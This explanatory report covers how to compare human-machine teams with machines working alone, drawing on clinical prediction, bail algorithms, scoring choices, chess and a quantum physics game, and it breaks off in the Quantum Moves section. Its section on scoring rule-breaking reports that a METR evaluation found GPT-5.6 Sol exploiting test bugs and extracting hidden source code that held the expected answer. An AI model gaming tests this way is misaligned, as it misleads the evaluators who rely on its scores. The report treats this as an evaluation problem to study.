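# Human-machine teams versus machines alone: what experiments show when people set the objective

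## The comparison and its terms

Research on human-machine teams compares how well people and computer systems do a task together with how well either does it alone. The tasks include reading medical scans, choosing students, searching archives and spotting fraudulent reviews. In each case people set the system's objective, such as finding tumours for a hospital or choosing university applicants who will finish their degrees. The open question is whether the results are better when people also take part in the work, for instance by checking the machine's answers and changing some of them, or when the machine works alone. Psychologists tested a version of this question in the mid-twentieth century, using arithmetic formulas instead of machines.

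### Who sets the aim and who does the work

This report compares three systems. A *person alone* does the task without the machine. In a *machine-only system*, people set the objective, which states what the work should achieve, and the machine makes every choice within the task. In a *hybrid system*, people also make, change or combine choices within the task.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the computer-science literature, sorts hybrids by how closely person and machine work together. In the simplest, the machine gives an answer and the person, who has the *final say*, accepts or replaces it. Other systems use an extra program that assigns each case either to the machine or to the person, who then answers alone. When the machine keeps most cases and passes a chosen few to a person, the arrangement is a *referral*. In the most closely integrated systems,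 person and machine correct each other's reasoning until they reach an answer. A system is not a hybrid if the person only instructs the machine beforehand. The survey likewise excludes systems in which people act only as teachers.

"Machine-only" therefore describes who makes the choices within the task, and does not mean that people are absent. Suppose a company is sued over a faulty brake part, and its lawyer must find the relevant emails among two million. She defines a relevant email as one in which an employee discusses failures of the part before the recall. A program then scores every email against her description and returns those above a cut-off. Nobody reads the emails during the search, so it is machine-only, but the program's only standard of relevance is hers. If she widens the description to include complaints from dealers, the same program returns a different list, and some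 emails that would have been errors under the old description are correct under the new one. The cut-off also depends on her, because someone has to decide whether missing a relevant email is worse than returning an irrelevant one.

If the lawyer then reads the emails that the program ranked highest and strikes out those she thinks irrelevant, the search becomes a hybrid. She is applying her own definition to each email, and she can do this badly even if the definition is good, because she may tire or misread a message and strike out one that her definition covers. Both versions of the search use her definition, so the comparison tests her reading and striking out.

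People do not always finish setting the objective before the work begins, so a comparison needs a way to tell setting the objective from doing the work. An intervention belongs to the objective if it changes which documents should be on the list, and to the work if it changes only which documents end up there. Halfway through, the lawyer might decide that emails from a subsidiary also count. This changes the correct list, so a fair comparison gives the machine-only system the same instruction. She might instead notice that the engineers had a nickname for the part and tell the program to look for it. This hint contributes to the work because it brings the program closer to the correct list without changing that list.

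In some tasks, it is hard to separate setting the objective from carrying it out. Punzi and colleagues use the running example of an online forum that must flag messages for moderation, such as hate speech or signs that someone may harm themselves. People write the policy, and a machine applies it to more messages than any staff could read. But the policy is vague in places, people revise it often, and the meaning of a message may depend on an event outside the platform. A moderator who overrules the machine on a borderline message may be correcting a mistake, or may be deciding for the first time what the policy means, in which case it is hard to say that the machine got anything wrong.

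### Synergy and augmentation

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of experiments that measured the person alone, the machine alone and the hybrid. It uses *augmentation* for cases where the hybrid performs better than the person alone, and *synergy* for cases where it performs better than both the person alone and the machine alone. A hybrid can therefore show augmentation even if it performs worse than the machine alone.

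In one experiment, participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake and, in a separate task, classified images of birds. In the hybrid condition, they saw each case with the machine's prediction, and sometimes with a description of how accurate the machine was on cases of that type. The experimenters kept the interface, the participant pool and the machine's accuracy the same in both tasks.

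| Task | Person alone | Machine-only | Hybrid | Hybrid minus person | Hybrid minus machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

On the hotel reviews, people working with the machine scored 69%, people alone 55%, and the machine alone 73%. The machine improved people's score by 14 points, which is called augmentation. There was no synergy, because the hybrid scored four points below the machine alone. The scores for the machine alone and people alone show which to use if only one is available. A travel site that knew only about the 14-point gain might well have hired reviewers to work with the machine, and so made its results worse.

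The human-machine hybrid showed synergy on the bird images, scoring 90% compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the machine alone. Synergy is measured against the better of the two, so the gain was nine points. Comparing the hybrid only with the machine would overstate the gain at 17 points, because people alone already outscored the machine by eight. A hybrid could even beat the machine comfortably and still do worse than the person alone, in which case removing the machine would improve the result.

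Out of every 100 hotel reviews, the machine alone got 73 right and the hybrid got 69, so participants spoiled four more of the machine's correct answers than they corrected wrong ones. Out of every 100 bird images, they corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are more accurate than the machine are also better at telling when to trust it. These two tasks can do little more than illustrate that hypothesis, because they differ in many other ways.

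The relevant comparison depends on what the person running the system is free to do. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure, because a person will make the decision anyway and the question is whether the machine helps. But people who discuss the potential of human-machine systems usually assume that the combination beats both of its parts, since otherwise they would use the better part alone.

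Philosophers and computer scientists often call synergy *complementarity*. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition in terms of loss, a measure of error for which lower is better:

L(hybrid) < min { L(person), L(machine) }

With the error rate as the loss, the hotel hybrid fails the condition because its 31% is above the smaller of 45% and 27%. The bird hybrid meets it because its 10% is below the smaller of 19% and 27%. The condition is relative, and Ferrario and colleagues point out that an unskilled person and an inaccurate machine can meet it just by doing less badly together than either does alone. It also can't be used to judge a single decision at the time someone makes it, because the losses are known only once there are right answers to compare with.

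### Clinical and statistical prediction

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the question its classic form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Psychologists at the time routinely used test results, life histories and interviews to predict how patients, prisoners and students would fare. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later defined the two methods. The clinical method combines such data by informal human judgement, sometimes after discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method combines them by a formal procedure such as an equation. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinician and formula had the same information, and the clinicians did not predict better in any of them.

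Meehl's stated thesis was more cautious than the result might suggest. He saw no convincing reason to assume that mathematical rules and a clinician's creativity suit any given task equally well, or that their relative merits stay the same from one task to another, as quoted in Sines's *Actuarial versus Clinical Prediction in Psychopathology*. The two therefore need to be compared task by task. The general finding in favor of statistical methods has nevertheless held up. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) gathered 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research and found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate overall, a milder conclusion than the one often associated with Meehl.

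Meehl had in effect compared a person alone with a machine-only system. Jack Sawyer's 1966 review included arrangements closer to a hybrid, because it separated collecting information from combining it. For example, an interviewer can collect information by meeting an applicant and writing down a rating, which a formula then combines with the test scores. Sawyer also considered clinicians who saw the statistical prediction along with the rest of the file before making their own. These clinicians had the final say, as this report uses the term, but the formula alone still predicted more accurately. Clinicians also failed to beat the formula when they had interviews that it lacked, although Meehl had allowed for the occasional decisive fact, such as a broken leg, that a formula leaves out.

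The psychologist Robyn Dawes took the division of labour further in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Linear models are formulas that multiply each variable by a weight and add up the results. In a "proper" model, statistical analysis of past cases supplies the weights that best predict the outcome, while an "improper" model gets its weights some other way. The crudest improper model puts all the variables on a common scale and weights them equally, so people decide only which variables count and whether more of each is good or bad.

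Even equal weights were enough to beat experts. At the University of Oregon, psychology faculty rated 111 graduate students on a five-point scale some years after admission, and Dawes tested what would have predicted those ratings. The admissions committee's own average ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A proper model built on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38 when Dawes checked it on students whose data had not shaped its weights. Equal weights on the same three variables reached .48. The committee's figure is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the students, as the committee had kept changing its rating scale, and because all of them had been admitted, which tends to lower such correlations. But the pattern recurred in the other studies Dawes tabulated, which included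 predictions of students' grades and psychiatric diagnoses.

Dawes's explanation was that people, especially experts, are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. His most striking evidence came from a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did.

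The Oregon study tested an early form of "people define, machine decides". People chose what to look for, and the formula then scored students the department had already admitted, with nobody adjusting the results. If a department ranked its applicants this way, people would define what to look for and the formula would decide whom to admit. Choosing the variables can come close to setting the objective. Dawes imagines a department that wants students who will achieve "professional self-actualization", which nobody could measure until twenty years after they graduate, if then. By picking test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, the department states its aim as fully as it can.

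Dawes's other main example also kept the two roles apart. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties and minority groups objected that it caused far worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. The policymakers named three criteria, which were stopping a person from firing back, avoiding serious injury, and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts, who had no say over the criteria, rated each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The city council accepted the bullet with the highest total score, which stopped people more effectively than the one then in use and was less likely to injure them.

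The Denver case shows how separating aims from measurements can settle a dispute. It leaves open whether another method would have chosen better, because nobody had a correct answer to check the choice against. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, and that any weighting would have selected one of those eight. The case also wasn't fully machine-only. Experts rated every bullet, as doctors had coded every biopsy, and the formula handled only the last step, whereas a program that reads two million emails does the coding too.

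Institutions were slow to let a model make the final decision. Dawes knew of four universities that used a linear model for admissions. All four used it only to screen applicants, and people then chose among those above the cut, so the whole procedure was a hybrid. *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a much more recent survey, found that about one in ten clinicians reported using a statistical method to reach their final assessment, while 80% weighed the data by their own experience and judgement.

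For any system whose objective people have set, we can ask whether a last human step like this raises the score and how much it requires of people. We have to ask the second question separately because synergy is a yes-or-no property. Ferrario and colleagues object that it ignores both the size of the gain and the effort, time, training and monitoring needed to get it. If the lawyer gave each of her two million emails ten seconds, the reading would take more than 5,500 hours, yet a hybrid that found one more relevant message than the program alone would still count as a success.

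## Turning a goal into a measure of success

Anyone who compares a hybrid with a machine-only system should decide how to score them before either one runs. Scoring requires reference answers, against which testers check each system's choices, and a measure that turns those checks into a number. A tester who picks either after seeing the results can often find one that makes the favoured system win. In the brake-part case, the lawyer cannot add relevant emails to the list and may remove some, but she will probably remove irrelevant ones too. Her work therefore looks harmful if the measure counts only the relevant emails kept, but useful if it counts only the irrelevant ones removed.

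### Where reference answers come from

Testers take reference answers from later outcomes, human judgements or automatic checks. A later outcome, such as whether a borrower repays or a patient survives, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the original choice, and it is often what the people who set the objective care about. But it can take years to observe. The department Dawes imagined would have waited two decades to learn which students flourished.

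The recorded outcome is often a stand-in for the one that matters. Nobody has a complete record of crimes, so tests of systems that predict reoffending use arrests or convictions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* trained models on 25,918 felony cases from one US county, using rearrest to stand in for a new offence. It had to simulate offences to check the models against actual offending. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so the errors in arrest data are not random, and a system can score well partly by predicting where the police will be. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* used convictions instead, because they require much stronger evidence, but this meant treating undetected crimes, and crimes that never led to a conviction, as if they had not happened.

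Some questions, such as whether an email is relevant, need human judgement because no later event will settle them. People can judge quickly, and they can judge rejected items as well as accepted ones. But they disagree, get tired, and may answer a different question from the one in the objective. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns against treating factual labels as judgements that someone broke a rule. If a forum bans threats but testers ask people to label messages that mention violence, a news report and a joke would both get the label, although neither is a threat. A moderator who rightly left them up would appear to have made two mistakes.

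An automatic check is a program that marks an answer, for example by comparing it with a key or running tests on software. It costs little to run and marks the same answer the same way every time. But it covers only what someone managed to write down as a test, so a system can pass without doing what the test's writer wanted.

Automatic checks also affect which tasks people test. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring tilts AI benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from messy real work. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published results that included tasks requiring judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations,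 and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A comparison that used only tasks that can be checked automatically could miss the work where a person has most to add.

### Rank correlation and top-k value

Even with perfect reference answers, the choice of measure can determine which system scores higher. Suppose a city has five leaking water mains and enough money to repair two. A machine-only system ranks the leaks from largest to smallest. In the hybrid, an engineer adjusts the machine's ranking. The city later meters all five mains and learns how much water each was losing.

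| Leak | Loss (thousand litres a day) | True rank | Machine-only rank | Hybrid rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

*Rank correlation* measures how closely a ranking agrees with the true order over the whole list. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the exact reverse. The common version, Spearman's, is

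ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of items, d is the difference between an item's rank and its true rank, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. With five items, the bottom of the fraction is 5 × 24 = 120.

- Machine-only: B and C are each one place out, so Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.
- Hybrid: C and E are each two places out, so Σd² = 4 + 4 = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

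*Top-k value* is the total value of the k items a system ranks highest, divided by the largest total any k items could give. Here k is 2, and the best pair, A and B, loses 80 thousand litres a day.

- Machine-only: A and C lose 50 + 10 = 60, so the score is 60/80 = 75%.
- Hybrid: A and B lose 50 + 30 = 80, so the score is 80/80 = 100%.

The machine scores higher on rank correlation, but the hybrid scores higher on top-two value. Spearman's formula uses only the leaks' ranks, not the litres lost, so the hybrid's score falls heavily for misplacing two small leaks. The machine's single swap would leave the second-largest leak running. Top-two value is the measure that fits the city's goal because the city can repair two mains.

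The result also depends on k, the number of repairs. With money for three, the machine would choose A, C and B and stop 90 thousand litres a day, the most that three repairs could stop, while the hybrid would choose A, B and E and stop 84 thousand. The budget should therefore determine k before anyone sees a ranking.

### Judges who share the hybrid's views

People who supply the reference answers may have the same blind spots as the person on the human-machine team. Suppose the program returns 100 emails, of which 80 meet the lawyer's definition of relevance. She removes 22, of which 12 are irrelevant and 10 are relevant emails whose engineering jargon she misreads. A judge who knows the jargon would count 12 good removals and 10 bad ones, for a net gain of two. A colleague with the same training as the lawyer would misread the same 10 emails and count all 22 removals as good.

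Testers can guard against this bias by choosing judges who took no part in the hybrid, giving them the written definition, and hiding which system returned each email. If a borderline email needs the lawyer's own ruling, she can rule on it without being told whether she struck it out. The bias can also favour the machine, for instance when language models judge relevance.

### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

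Later outcomes are also incomplete when someone's decision determines whether the outcome can occur. Alexander D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls this problem from advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when a loan officer approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, but there were no records to check when the officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Leaving out the refused applicants doesn't solve it, because the officers may have refused them for good reasons that weren't recorded.

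Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty by predicting what the defendant would do if released. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases to make that prediction. They knew how released defendants had behaved, but not how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If judges had jailed people who seemed risky in ways the records didn't show, an algorithm tested on the records alone would look better than it was.

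The researchers relied on the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random and that some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100. Because the cases were divided by chance, the two groups should be much alike. The algorithm picks the ten defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers count them as jailed. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released, and the records show how all 80 behaved because they were in fact released. If they committed fewer offences than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose the extra ten to jail better than the strict judge did.

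This method never needs an outcome for anyone the lenient judge jailed. But it doesn't quite test a machine-only system, because the lenient judge has already made the first ten choices.

Judges released many defendants whom the algorithm rated as very high risk. In one simulation, using the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. In the main analysis, "crime" meant failing to return to court. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges, because the simulated algorithm releases some defendants who were actually jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved.

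A randomised trial is another way to deal with missing outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to demand cash bail or release the person without it. In randomly chosen cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from a formula based on age and eight or nine facts about criminal history. The judge always made the final decision. Random assignment makes the two sets of cases comparable, so the researchers could work out the difference in error rates even with some outcomes missing. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions.

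The formula never decided a case alone, so the trial could only place its performance within limits. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the judge demanded bail and the formula would not have, which made up 89 of the 943 cases decided without a recommendation, or about 9%. The judge was right about those who would have offended on release and the formula was right about the rest, but the number who would have offended is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 89. By D'Amour's version of the calculation, that leaves a range of about 19 percentage points for the difference in error rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by using both halves of the trial. They found that the formula alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

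The two bail studies tested different machines and scored them differently, which may be why they seem to disagree. In Dane County, the formula recommended bail in 36% of the cases decided without its help, while the judge demanded it in 25%. The error rate gave equal weight to demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well and releasing someone who would offend, and the formula made more errors of the first kind. A county more worried about crime might weigh the two errors differently. D'Amour notes that the two errors can hurt different people. In lending, a default hurts the lender and a needless refusal hurts the applicant. The weights are therefore part of the objective, and the people who set the objective should choose them before the test. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided choosing weights by holding either jailing or crime constant and measuring the change in the other.

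### Goals missing from the score

People sometimes score badly because they are pursuing a goal that the score omits. A New York judge might accept a few more missed court dates to keep violent defendants in jail. The judge would then seem to predict poorly if the score counted only missed dates.

Judges might care especially about violent crime or racial inequality, so Kleinberg and colleagues measured both. In their simulations, the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities. It is therefore hard to defend the judges' record by saying they were pursuing either goal.

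Such checks cover only the goals that someone thought of and could measure. In a later report on New York, the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) points out that a judge may be more lenient towards young defendants or those with unusual family circumstances, and that researchers don't know the judge's preferences. The economist Ashesh Rambachan studied 758,027 pretrial decisions in the city and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This figure is a share of judges, not of decisions, so Courthouse News was wrong to conclude from it that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. In the same article, Rambachan cautions that whether replacing judges would be an improvement depends on the justice system's goals.

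An average score can also hide differences between groups. Ferrario and colleagues note that a hybrid may outperform both the person and the machine overall, but not for some groups of people. If equal treatment is one of the aims, researchers have to report the score for each group separately.

The practical remedy is to list the goals beforehand and say how each will count. Some can be weighted, as stopping power and bystander safety were in Denver. Others work better as requirements that every system must meet, such as a limit on the error rate for any group. A written list also stops supporters of a losing system from claiming, after seeing the results, that it served a different goal.

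### Scoring rule-breaking

Testers need to decide beforehand how to score a system that reaches the right answer by breaking the rules of the test. A 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on that decision. METR was measuring the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can manage. To calculate it, testers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run the model several times on each. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take an expert two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model itself can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

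GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In its post of June 2026, METR (2026) gave three estimates:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
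|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement of what the model can do. Its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, gives 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The highest estimate is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. The choice of rule changed the estimate more than twentyfold. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had put the usual statistical uncertainty in time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models.

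Whether cheating counts as success or failure could also affect how a hybrid compares with a machine alone. Suppose a programmer supervises the model and stops it whenever it searches for the hidden answers. She lowers the score if cheating counts as success, but she may raise it if cheating counts as failure, because the model might solve the task properly after she stops it. Testers therefore need a written definition of cheating, a method of detecting it and a rule for scoring it, and all three must apply to people as well as machines. Every system should also get the same instructions, since METR believes that the exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

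### Objectives that people revise

If the lawyer's definition of a relevant email doesn't change, testers can prepare the reference answers before either search begins. But people often discover what they want only after seeing some results. For example, the lawyer might decide midway to include a subsidiary's emails. Testers then have to record the change, pass it on to the machine-only system and score both lists against the final definition.

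Suppose 1,000 emails meet the original definition, and the program finds 900 of them. The new definition adds 200 emails from the subsidiary. The hybrid finds 870 of the original emails and 170 of the added ones, or 1,040 of 1,200. Under the new definition, the hybrid scores 87% and the program's old list scores 75%. But the program made that list using the original definition. If it runs again with the new definition and finds 180 of the added emails along with the same 900, it reaches 1,080 of 1,200, or 90%, which is higher than the hybrid's score.

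Running the program again tests the work fairly, but it may hide a benefit of the hybrid. The lawyer might have thought of the subsidiary only because she was reading emails, and the rerun gives the machine-only system that idea too. To measure this benefit, testers can randomly assign similar lawyers to the two systems and let each lawyer revise the definition at the same fixed points, after seeing her own system's results but not its score.

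The lawyers may then finish with different definitions of what counts. Scoring each list only by its own lawyer's definition would reward a lawyer for narrowing hers to fit what her system had already found, so testers can score both lists under both definitions. If one list wins both times, it is better whichever definition is used. If each list wins only under its own lawyer's definition, the lawyers disagree about the objective, and the person who commissioned the search has to say which definition serves the case.

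## Choosing the systems to compare

After deciding how to score the work, testers have to choose which systems will do it. A human-machine team can win because its opponent was weak or badly built, and then testers learn little about the value of human help. This can happen even when nobody disputes the score, as two searches with exact objectives show, one in chess and one in atomic physics.

### Fair opponents

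The baseline should be the strongest machine-only system that the organisation could use, which may not be the program inside the hybrid. The lawyer in the brake-part case, for example, might work with a simple program because it shows her which words raised an email's score, while a more accurate program gives no such explanation. Comparing her hybrid with the simple program alone measures what her reading changes, but her firm also needs a comparison with the more accurate program to decide whether to use the hybrid at all. Without that second comparison, testers may find that she improves the search but miss that the more accurate program would do better on its own.

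Testers rarely know in advance which machine-only system is strongest, so they can try several kinds, including the simplest standard methods. They can ask someone who expects the machines to win to tune these systems. The tuning should use cases that are not in the test and get as much effort as the hybrid's design did. Testers should also run each program on problems with known answers first, because a bug can look like a limit on what machines can do.

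To test whether people judge better than programs, testers need to give every system the same information. If a lawyer has interviewed engineers, the program should get her notes. Some information is hard to pass on, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Testers can still compare a judge who sees the defendant with a program that has only the file, but this shows only which arrangement works better, since the judge may do better just by seeing more. What people learned before the test also counts as information, so tests of document searches need to correct for documents that people had already read.

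Both systems should also have the same budget and deadline. Suppose the program costs $2,000 to run and the lawyer spends 40 hours checking its results at $150 an hour. The hybrid then costs $8,000, so the machine-only system should also have $8,000, which might pay for a larger model or several passes over every email. The better system may change with the budget, so testers learn more by comparing the two at several budgets.

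The people in the test should resemble those who will do the job, with similar training and practice with the tool. Members of the public who sort reviews for an hour may do worse than professional moderators, while enthusiasts who volunteer may do better than employees at the end of a shift. If 500 people try a problem and testers report only the best result, the machine should get 500 attempts too. Even then, the best result is a fair measure only if the organisation could pick it out in practice. A physicist can calculate which of 500 solutions is best, but a law firm with 500 lists of emails has no answer key to check them against, so it should use the average result.

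### A second machine and a fixed rule

Even when a human-machine team beats a machine in a fair comparison, the result doesn't show why the team won. Suppose a program sorts 800 of 1,000 emails correctly, and a lawyer who has the final say raises the total to 860. The gain may come from her legal knowledge, or simply from having someone check the answers.

To find out, testers can put a second program in the lawyer's place. It gets the same emails and the first program's answers, and it can overrule those answers. It should differ in design from the first program (it could be a different language model, for example), since two copies would tend to make the same mistakes. If the second program raises the total to 850, most of the lawyer's gain could have come from any competent second opinion, and she adds only ten emails to what the two programs achieve. The pair is a machine-only system,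 so it becomes the new baseline.

The other control is a fixed rule for combining independent answers. The lawyer and the program each score every email from 0 to 10 without seeing the other's score, and a rule that the testers chose beforehand averages the two scores and keeps every email with an average above 5. If this sorts 880 emails correctly, the lawyer's scores contain useful information, but she loses some of it when she decides when to overrule the program. Sawyer's clinicians, who saw the formula's prediction and still did worse than the formula, may have had a similar problem. If the rule sorts only 820 correctly, the lawyer gets 40 more emails right by deciding case by case. The fixed-rule system is still a hybrid because a person supplies half of the scores.

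Averaging two estimates can help even when neither party has special insight. Suppose a water main loses 52 thousand litres a day, an engineer estimates 40 thousand and a machine estimates 60 thousand. The average is 50 thousand, which is closer than either estimate because one is too low and the other too high. If the estimates are 58 and 66 thousand, both are too high, and the average of 62 thousand is worse than the better estimate. Two machines can also err in opposite directions, so testers should average two machines' answers as well before they credit the engineer with the improvement.

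### Freestyle and correspondence chess

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like during a game, including engines (programs that calculate and evaluate moves). The first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament took place online in June 2005. Four days before it ended, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

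Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, then won. Playing as "ZackS" with three ordinary computers, they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 points to 1.5. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their opponents included grandmasters rated 1,000 points above them. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated that far below an opponent would be expected to score about one point in 300 games without help.

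The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on agreement among the engines. Each man then analysed different lines, and they compared the promising ones across engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine judged different types of position, and Stephen had tested one of their openings in hundreds of earlier games. In the decisive game, they rejected a move that almost every engine ranked first and chose a queen move that fitted their own plan.

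The tournament showed that weak players with a good method could beat much stronger players who also had engines, but not that the amateurs' decisions improved on what their engines would have played alone. Dobrov's team was also a hybrid, and the final lasted only four games. Testing the amateurs' contribution would have required a machine-only opponent with the same three computers and prepared openings as ZackS, and an automatic rule for choosing among the engines' moves. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that the tournament's most powerful computers, two Hydra machines with 16 and 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals. But Hydra used different hardware and software, so its elimination doesn't isolate the human contribution either.

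Later events gave mixed results. A team using Hydra hardware won the second tournament (ChessBase, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In the sixth, in 2007, a 32-processor computer called Mission Control played on its own and came first in a qualifier with 112 participants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It then came sixth in the ten-player final. Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master, won the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

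The 2007 final is better evidence for human help than the 2005 one, because a machine-only system took part and a married couple with an engine finished well ahead of it. But the husband, Vasik Rajlich, wrote Rybka, one of the leading engines of the time. The couple may have won through better chess judgement, better openings or a better engine, and the final standings don't show which. The same computer also finished first in one event and sixth in another, which shows how much a ranking can vary between two short events.

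Correspondence chess players have far more time, often days for a single move, and may consult engines throughout. Before engines were strong, the best players won by wide margins. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In the 33rd championship final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten were wins only because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event, as Tani (2025) explains in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. All 120 games between the surviving players were draws, and the ten players credited with wins against Dronov shared the title.

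The next final had similar results. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, and Tani (2026) reported in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that all of them were draws. Nickel (2025) reports in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are now drawn.

These draws are compatible with humans no longer contributing anything, but they would also occur if people still improved some moves and the opponent's engine was strong enough to draw anyway. Nearly everyone gets the same score, so the scores can't be used to decide between these explanations, although some people take them as proof of the first. The tournaments also lack an entrant known to have played its engine's first choice at every move. If such an entrant drew all its games, human help would have made no difference to the result, but it might still have affected the quality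 of the moves.

The International Correspondence Chess Federation has looked for ways to produce more decisive games. In August 2025, it announced an unrated trial in which games begin from deliberately unbalanced positions, so that one player must convert an advantage while the other tries to avoid losing (Bokar, 2025, *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration*). Another trial keeps the normal starting position and awards extra points for a draw with more material on the board. Unbalanced positions would suit a test of human help better, because the machine-only system and the hybrid could each play both sides of the same position, and because the extra points would change the objective.

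### The Quantum Moves retraction

Quantum Moves is a computer game in which players look for ways to control atoms. In its best-known level, an atom sits in a fixed optical tweezer, a beam of light that holds it in place. The player moves a second tweezer to fetch the atom and carry it to a target. The game draws the atom as water in a well, and the player has to move quickly without spilling it.

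The objective is exact. Physicists score a solution by its *fidelity*, which measures how closely the atom's final state matches the target state:

F = |⟨φ|U|ψ⟩|²

Here ψ is the atom's starting state, φ is the target state, and U is the effect of everything the tweezers do in between. Fidelity runs from 0 to 1, and the aim was to reach 0.999 in as little time as possible, because the transfer is hard only when it is fast.

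In *Exploring the Quantum Speed Limit with Computer Games* (*Nature*, 2016), Sørensen and colleagues reported that players succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed. In their hybrid, players supplied rough solutions and an algorithm refined them. The main machine-only method, KASS, started from computer-generated guesses. The researchers reported 2,400 runs of about six hours each, and concluded that players had used intuition to find something that an enormous search had not found.

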